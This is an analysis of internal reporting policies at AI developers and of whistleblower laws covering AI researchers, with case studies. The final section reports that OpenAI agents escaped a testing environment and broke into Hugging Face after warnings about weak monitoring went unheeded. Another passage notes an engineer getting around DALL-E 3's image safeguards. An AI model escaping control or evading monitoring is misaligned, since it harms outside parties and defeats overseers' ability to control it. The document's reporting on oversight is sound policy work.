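### OpenAI's two tracks

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page version. The new version covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. Contract workers must report concerns to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency.

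OpenAI sorts concerns into two kinds and handles them differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A breach of law or company policy, or a danger to health and safety at work | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
| Where to take it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the anonymous Integrity Line | Preferably normal working discussions, but Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
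| Who handles it | An investigator, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance staff, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether anyone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
| Feedback | Acknowledgement within two working days as a target, and normally an update within 30 days | Notice that the review has ended |

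OpenAI's safety track accepts concerns about lawful conduct, which many reporting systems would reject. But OpenAI states that a safety review is not a formal investigation, and it promises deadlines and a conflict-of-interest check only for misconduct reports.

It can also be hard to tell which track applies. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for dangerous abilities. But OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A researcher who notices a skipped test may not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose, and finding out would require the kind of investigation that only the misconduct track provides.

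OpenAI's managers keep some influence even over misconduct cases, because the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The company may also notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious enough.

The Integrity Line lets staff exchange messages with Compliance without giving their names, and OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that might identify them. This protects staff well when they report a problem that hundreds of colleagues can see, but much less when only two people ran the test in question.

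OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. That exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves room for argument whenever a manager gives a reason other than retaliation for punishing someone, as OpenAI did when it dismissed an executive in January 2026. For some complaints, including retaliation, Compliance may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after the case closes, but a bad annual appraisal could easily come later.

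OpenAI's policy allows staff to go to a government authority at any time without telling the company, but treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. According to the policy's EU appendix, the law there protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. OpenAI (2026) adds in its announcement of the policy that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in a protected disclosure.

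The biggest change from the earlier version is in how concerns about lawful conduct are handled. OpenAI (2024) treated objections to product launches as concerns about "business or policy decisions" and referred them to the teams responsible. A researcher's concern that a launch was unsafe could therefore have gone to the people planning it. The 2024 policy also made feedback discretionary and set no deadlines.

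Two other changes weakened OpenAI's policy. The 2024 policy counted any violation of company rules on AI safety as a reportable breach, but the new policy's list of misconduct mentions only intentional violations of those rules. The 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who had used the Integrity Line anonymously. The new policy's main text has no such ban, although OpenAI still promises to respect anonymity.

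### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing its models and managing their most serious risks. AIWI notes that other violations of law or company policy fall under separate policies that Anthropic had not published.

Under the December 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president. Staff could report anonymously through a system from the hotline company NAVEX. The policy also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models, though AIWI wanted to clarify how far that coverage extended.

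Anthropic revised its reporting policy in March 2026, according to a web page that the company has updated with each change to its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2023). The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option could help someone who is unsure of the rules and does not want to accuse a colleague.

The scope of this channel depends on what the company has promised in its scaling policy. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted several shortfalls, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. An employee could have reported a four-month gap as a breach before that change, but afterwards would have been raising a concern about conduct the policy allowed.

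Larger changes to developers' promises also leave employees with fewer breaches to report, even if the danger hasn't changed. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, assessed nine AI developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approach certain danger levels.

### Who inside the company can delay a release

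OpenAI's Compliance staff can pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The advisory group consists of staff who advise management on the risks of new models. Leaders can override its advice, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove that power.

The board committee is stronger because it can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed, according to OpenAI's September 2024 announcement. But the Raising Concerns Policy does not mention that power or give employees a direct route to the committee, and Compliance decides whether a concern reaches it.

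Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that appoints some of the company's directors, gained new powers in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. These powers could help the trustees discover that tests were inadequate, but none lets them delay a release. Anthropic has also clarified that it can still pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the scaling policy does not require it, which leaves the decision with the company.

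The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without senior executives' agreement. Meta is developing a procedure for sending reports about AI risks to its Chief AI Officer, its Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance function. An executive who receives such a report may well have the power to delay a release but may also be the person most eager to launch it.

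### One concern under both policies

Suppose a researcher believes her company is about to deploy a model without adequate testing. The release would break no law, and the tests meet the company's written rules.

Her concern clearly counts at OpenAI, because the policy's examples include gaps in the launch process. She raises it with the launch team, as OpenAI prefers, and the team disagrees. She then writes to Compliance, which consults experts on the subject. OpenAI has no rule against consulting experts who worked on the launch.

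Compliance then asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If the head of the launch knew the tests were weak and accepted the risk, Compliance may conclude that they did and close the review, even if no one independent has judged whether the tests are good enough. George Galatis could not get an independent answer at Millstone either.

At Anthropic, the researcher must first work out whether she has a breach to report. In its 2024 review, the company listed its failure to use some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities as a shortfall, so a similar flaw could have qualified. If the tests meet every written requirement, the published policy does not seem to cover her concern. But Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its whistleblowing policy did cover credible safety concerns, even when no specific policy had been violated.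 Those terms are presumably in an unpublished policy, so outsiders cannot check them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the concern count? | Yes | Not under the published policy, unless it may be a breach of the scaling policy |
| Who receives it? | Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer, if it may be a breach |
| Must the reviewers be independent of the launch? | No rule for safety concerns | Apparently yes |
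| Does the release wait for an answer? | No rule | The company may pause but does not have to |
| Is there a deadline for an answer? | Not for safety concerns | Apparently not |
| Can the researcher appeal? | No procedure | Apparently not |

The "apparently" entries for Anthropic are inferences from the institute's 2026 scores for its policy. The lack of a rule on timing may be the most important gap, because even a careful answer is of little use to the researcher after the release. Norway's safety delegates avoid this problem because they can stop the work before they get an answer.

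### Companies that have not published a policy

Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have published only parts of their reporting policies. Future of Life Institute researchers found that Google's public code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, but that the detailed rules are internal. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that the public cannot access.

Survey answers fill some of the gaps. In late 2025, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said that if it misses a deadline, the person who made the report may go to the board or to regulators. This was the strongest promise on timing that any company made in the survey, and OpenAI had no deadlines at the time.

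xAI promised much less. It said that its policy covered violations of law but did not tick the options for breaches of its own safety framework or for dangers that break no rule. It allowed anonymous reports without specifying any technical protection for the reporter's identity. It did say that its investigators could look into senior managers without approval.

Other developers publish even less. Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and prohibits retaliation. The French company Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy. The institute found no public policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

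### How outsiders rate the policies

The institute scored 29 features of each company's policy from 0 to 10, drawing on an international standard for whistleblowing systems, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It gave a zero wherever it had no information. Seven outside experts then graded each company's overall governance, using these scores as part of their evidence. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not complete the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). For xAI, the institute reused the 2025 answers.

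The table gives the averages for July 2026. The last row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
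| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Overall, late 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, partly because some of the scores look wrong. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy promises it, and full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although its policy has no such channel. Correcting the first score would raise OpenAI's overall average to about 5.6, and correcting both would return it to 5.4.

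Unpublished promises are also hard to assess. Google scored about as well as the two companies with published policies, although much of its score must rest on answers that outsiders cannot check. Yet the institute gave Google zero for prompt acknowledgement and 2 out of 10 for timely feedback in both editions, despite the deadlines Google had described in 2025. Meta's score for rules specific to AI safety rose from 0 to 8 while the AI procedure it had described was still under development.

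No company received any points for measuring whether its reporting system works, having an outsider certify it, or monitoring for at least a year whether people who report concerns face retaliation. Only Meta received points for training.

AIWI examined OpenAI's 2024 policy more closely, comparing it with the EU directive and with principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It then asked specialists to contribute and review the results. They included a professor who had led work on the international standard, an employment lawyer, and a former Apple employee who says the company retaliated against her. AIWI made 13 recommendations and sent its findings to OpenAI.

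AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judges that the new version at least partly meets eight of the 13, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI replied that it had begun the revision before receiving the findings, so the improvements are not clear evidence that outside criticism prompted them.

AIWI still found no appeal procedure, no clear guarantee that Compliance is independent of executives, and no sign that OpenAI measures how well the system performs. It also questioned whether employees could enforce the promise against retaliation. American employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, and an employment contract may override a policy, so an employee could be left with only statutory protection. AIWI also noted that the policy omitted some procedures that California law requires, such as monthly updates to certain reporters,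 though OpenAI may follow them in practice.

AIWI advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier, because if 90 of every 100 whistleblowers go to their employer first, they will make up 90 per cent of retaliation cases even when every route carries the same risk. The advice is still sensible, since a lawyer can explain which protections apply before the employee takes a step that is hard to undo.

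### What staff know and what companies publish

A good policy won't help employees who have never heard of it or are afraid to ask about it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system, according to *AI Companies*, a page for AIWI's publication campaign. In an anonymous survey, one person said it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report.

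These accounts are plausible, and fear of asking would explain why staff do not know about a policy that is on their company's own website. But AIWI does not say how many people it asked or how it chose them, and people who distrust their employer may be more likely to answer a whistleblowing group. The evidence shows that some AI staff do not know or trust their reporting channels, but not how common this is. An anonymous survey of a company's staff would be much more informative. The institute's standard for good practice is that at least 70 per cent agree in such a survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

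No frontier developer that AIWI or the institute assessed publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. But AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 per cent of some 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases, and the institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the companies that are open about their internal systems.

Anthropic has come closest to publishing information on how its reporting system is used. According to AIWI, it informally shared such information during a review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It has also promised to check compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring and through internal and outside reviews. If it published the results, the number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, as in any industry. It would be more useful to know how many safety concerns led the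 company to change a test, add a safeguard or delay a release.

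## Where AI researchers can report outside the company, and what protects them

If a company closes a safety review without changing anything, a researcher there can take the concern to a public body. Whether the law protects the researcher depends on their job and location, who receives the report, and often whether the danger involves breaking a rule.

Two hypothetical researchers at a large frontier developer illustrate the difference. Ana finds that her company skipped a test that its published safety framework requires. Ben believes that a model his company is about to release would help criminals attack hospital computers, and that patients would die. His company has run every test it promised, and no specific rule forbids the release.

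### California's law for AI whistleblowers

California has the most detailed rules. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The Act's whistleblower section covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Ana and Ben both do this kind of work. The Act forbids the company to punish them, or to bind them by contract to silence, if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

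1. The company has broken the Act. Large developers must comply with their own published frameworks, so this covers Ana.
2. The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk.

Under the Act, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Ben fears that human criminals will use the model as a tool, so the Act does not seem to protect him even if hundreds of patients could die. It would protect him if he feared that the model would give expert-level help with an equally deadly biological weapon.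 A chatbot that contributed to many separate suicides would also fall outside the definition, because no single incident would be large enough.

California's law protects covered employees who report a danger only if it meets this catastrophic threshold, but it protects them when they report a breach of the Act however small the likely harm. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the law as protecting safety disclosures only above the threshold, which leaves out reports of breaches.

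Ana can go to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, outside researchers, and California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies and the public report critical safety incidents to that office under the Act. If Ana went to that office, she would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law for protection.

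Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. The monthly updates go further than OpenAI's published policy, which sets no deadline for answering safety concerns. But the Act does not require an independent investigator or a pause in the release, and a quarterly summary could reach the board after the launch.

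If the company retaliates, Ana can sue it herself, whereas a worker under section 11(c) depends on government lawyers to sue. If she was dismissed, for example, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the judge thinks that 65 per cent likely, the company has met the usual civil standard but probably not this one.

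The judge can also issue a temporary order before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding, the judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal, and it could matter more to Ana than compensation years later. If she wins, the court can also make the company pay her legal fees.

### Whether late amendments hollowed out the law

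*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The Assembly rewrote much of the bill on 5 September 2025, and the governor signed it on 29 September, according to the California Legislature's analysis for lawmakers, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

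The final definition leaves out contractors, as well as employees who come across a danger outside their own work, such as a security engineer who notices that someone has copied a model or a product manager who reads test results that alarm her. The company could also argue in court about who is covered, since "responsible for" could mean a whole safety department or only the people who sign off on risks.

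The Act still preserves California's general whistleblower law for employees outside its narrow definition. That law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a state or federal statute to a government agency or to a manager. If Ana worked in product management, it would still protect her report of the skipped test. But it would not protect a product manager who warned that a model could help build a biological weapon if the company had broken no law. The narrow definition therefore does the most harm to employees whose concerns are about lawful conduct. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is critical of the Act overall but credits it with recognising the need for a secure channel, protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

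### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers must rely on the state's general Labor Law, which is better for Ben than California's AI law. The Labor Law protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of law or what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before they go to a public body, but not if, for example, they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence.

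Most states protect only reports of illegality. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception, but Illinois is another. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has covered employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The state's legislature has also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). Ben would not need SB 315 for protection, because the Whistleblower Act already covers his kind of concern.

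### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches in listed areas of EU law, and since August 2026 those areas have included the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report to a public authority without telling the employer first. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If someone is treated worse at work after reporting, the employer must prove that it had another reason for the treatment.

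The Directive protects reports of breaches, so it seems to help Ben less than Ana. But Ben could argue that releasing the model without stronger safeguards would breach the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the EU's code of practice for these developers includes help with cyberattacks among those risks. A broad duty like this turns many dangers into possible breaches, as the American duty to remove recognised hazards does in factories.

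In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and then exchange encrypted messages with the office. Someone in San Francisco can also send a report, but the EU Whistleblower Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so that person cannot count on a European court to protect their job in the United States.

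Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law, if they reasonably believe that the danger is likely and that reporting it is in the public interest. This covers Ben. The British Act also protects reports that a company has broken a legal obligation, including one under foreign law, so if Ana worked in London, she could report that her employer had violated California's Act. Contract terms that forbid a protected disclosure are void.

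Ana and Ben could safely tell their employer, but it is less clear which British regulator they should tell. The 1998 Act makes it easiest to report to bodies on an official list, each of which covers its own subject, but Parliament has created no regulator for frontier AI. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety inspectorate, is on the list for dangers to the public from people's work. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, was not on it in 2025. The Act protects people who tell a journalist only under stricter conditions, such as having already told the employer and acting reasonably in all the circumstances.

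### Two bills before Congress

No American federal law protects AI staff in general when they report concerns. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that employees of publicly traded companies may have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only if their report involves shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules. It isn't clear that either Ana's or Ben's report does.

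The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect whistleblowers who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The second is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

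The bill covers current and former employees and contractors who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 1792*, a worker who suffers retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay. Employers could not use contracts signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration.

This bill would help Ben more than Ana. He could say that his company was failing to respond to a specific danger. Ana's company broke a framework that is binding under state law, so skipping the test might not violate any federal law. She would have to show that the test mattered to a substantial danger, which might be hard if nobody knows what the test would have found.

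Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the House version. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee with jurisdiction to support the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers were still negotiating in late November. In late September, Grassley also tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. His bill was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)).

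The other bill in the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no whistleblower clause. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as legislative text for one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the broader draft did include whistleblower protections.

The FRONTIER Act would create an office in the Commerce Department to take confidential reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public, presumably including employees. The office would have to review reports from companies but not those from the public. This route would be of little use to Ben because it is for incidents that have already happened, and the danger he predicts has not.

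The bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents this as a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among the clause's targets.

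California's ban on retaliation fits none of the three subjects, so it would probably survive. The requirement to send whistleblowers monthly updates might not survive, because the bill's definition of transparency includes what a developer tells any "person" about how it manages catastrophic risk. California might also lose the power to make companies follow a published framework. Ana would then have no state violation to report. But the federal bill would require large developers to follow their frameworks, and California's general law also protects reports of federal violations. The bill leaves in place general laws that do not single out AI developers, so Ben should keep his protection in New York and Illinois.

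If Congress passed both bills, breaking a published framework would become a federal violation, and the whistleblower bill would protect Ana for reporting it. That looks unlikely soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act since its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed. Both bills lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses takes office, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

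The table assumes that each researcher works where the law applies.

| Law or bill | Does it protect Ana, who reports the skipped test? | Does it protect Ben, who reports the danger to hospitals? |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI law | Yes | Apparently not, because people would direct the attacks |
| California's general law | Yes | No |
| New York and Illinois general laws | Probably, where state law makes the framework binding | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
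| EU Directive and AI Act | Probably | Probably, if he links the danger to the duty to reduce systemic risks |
| British disclosure law | Yes | Yes, if he reasonably thinks someone is likely to be in danger |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Uncertain | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | No |

### What the recipients can do with a report

Protection lets researchers keep their jobs after they report a concern, but someone still has to judge whether the report is right and make the company act, and few of those who receive reports can do both.

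| Recipient | What it can compel | Ability to check a technical claim |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, through a lawsuit | The AI law does not require technical staff |
| EU AI Office | Documents, access for testing, risk reduction and withdrawal of a model; fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Its own AI specialists, though many of its staff do other work |
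| British Health and Safety Executive | A halt to work that risks serious injury | Expertise mainly in workplaces |
| British AI Security Institute | Nothing | Specialists who test frontier models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | Specialists who test models by agreement with developers |
| US Commerce Department, if the FRONTIER Act passed | Suspension of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A new office, with advice from licensed outside verifiers |

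A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large in California, and it is trivial for the biggest developers. The California Act gives the Attorney General no express power to stop a release. The office can pass an employee's report to federal or state agencies, which may be its most useful response to a technical warning. The Act probably also protects employees who report directly to the federal testing centre, since it accepts any "federal authority" as a recipient, but the centre could not order a fix.

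The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary much stronger powers. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk adds cyber weapons to California's list. A hospital-hacking tool in the hands of criminals could therefore qualify, but only if the likely harm passed the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

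From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary will be anonymous and leave out trade secrets and security details. The Act doesn't require it to cover whether the company fixed anything.

### Trade secrets and classified work

A useful report from Ana or Ben would probably contain confidential test results. California's AI law bars the company from using a contract to block a protected report to one of the listed recipients, or any report protected by the state's general whistleblower law. The EU Directive lets people disclose trade secrets when necessary to reveal a breach.

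The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a US federal law, also treats the two researchers differently. It gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ana qualifies, but Ben might be protected from dismissal in New York and still face a claim over the documents he handed in. He could lower that risk by describing the danger and letting the agency request the files, but an agency with no power to demand them might never see the evidence.

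Government work creates another gap in protection. California's Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a researcher on a defence project may have less protection than a colleague on other work. Secrecy also makes reports harder to assess, because an official who cannot show the researcher's test results to an outside expert has to judge them alone or rely on the company's explanation.

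### The case for broader protection and the case against

Supporters of broader protection argue that the most serious AI dangers may not be illegal yet. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model in a cybersecurity test would break out and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had warned the government. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. They add that the "substantial and specific danger" standard has protected federal employees for decades. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025) also argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements deter AI staff from going to the government.

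More reports could mean more leaks. A warning that a model can find flaws in hospital software might include the flaws, and a copy in a congressional office would be a target for foreign spies. This is a good argument against protecting the publication of technical details, but a weaker one against protecting reports to public bodies, because governments can set up a secure place to send them, as the EU has. Staff who have no safe official route may also be more likely to go to the press.

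Disputes over judgement are harder to deal with. Competent researchers disagree about how dangerous a model is, and a company can't let each of them veto a launch. Broader protection would give Ben the right to keep his job after warning the authorities, but not a veto. However, an employer may keep an underperforming researcher who has filed a report rather than risk a trial. A judge would also have to decide whether Ben's fear was reasonable, and might understand the tests no better than the Attorney General does.

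The standard would screen out some weak claims. Courts that apply it to federal employees consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Ben could point to a named model, a launch date and a kind of attack. A colleague who thinks the company's whole research programme will lead to a loss of control in ten years would struggle to show that this danger is specific, so even the broader bill might not protect their warning.

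## Disputes over safety concerns at AI developers

The public has so far learned about disputes at AI developers mainly from news reports, open letters and company statements. These sources often establish that an employee noticed a danger and told someone. They provide much weaker evidence about whether the company investigated and fixed the problem, or why the employee later lost their job, because the company holds most of the records and each side chooses what to publish.

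### Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024

In late 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, which Microsoft used in Copilot Designer. By his account, he reported this to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the generator, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. He said that Copilot Designer still produced violent and sexualised images and that Microsoft had not acted on his requests to withdraw it.

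Microsoft replied that it had strong internal channels for such concerns. Within days it blocked some of the prompts that had produced the images. The company may already have been working on the filters, but Jones had been asking for about three months, so publicity probably helped.

A bigger dispute that spring was over OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they accepted a non-disparagement clause, which barred them indefinitely from criticizing the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, told the New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million. Like OceanGate's lawsuit against Lochridge, the threat could deter people from speaking out even after they had left their jobs. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported on them, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

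In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted the letter, titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked developers to stop using non-disparagement clauses against people who raise risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect staff who go public after other routes have failed.

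OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)). The committee was a week old, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI (2024)). A concern about one of his own decisions would therefore have come before him. He left the committee that September.

Platformer objected that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. The complaint is fair, because outsiders could not judge the warning without those details. But the signatories said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and people who knew the details risked a lawsuit by disclosing them.

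In July, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the SEC that the company's severance and non-disclosure terms were illegal, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The article also reports that OpenAI's leaders hurried safety tests of GPT-4 Omni and released the model in May 2024 despite employees' concerns about the schedule. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The employees' concerns had therefore reached people who could have delayed the launch, but it isn't clear whether anyone independent of the launch then assessed them.

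### A warning before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and broke into the company Hugging Face. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, who cite the New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar, without mentioning the warnings.

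If the account is right, staff noticed the problem and reported it to people who could have fixed it but didn't. As at Westray, an easier way to report would not have helped. On the day of the House letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring tools flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident. Detecting a breach is easier in a replay because the engineers already know what happened, but the result suggests that what the two employees asked for could have worked.

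California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the breach, broke its own internal policies, and put rapid development ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

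None of these allegations has been tested in court, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. The company also said it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one.

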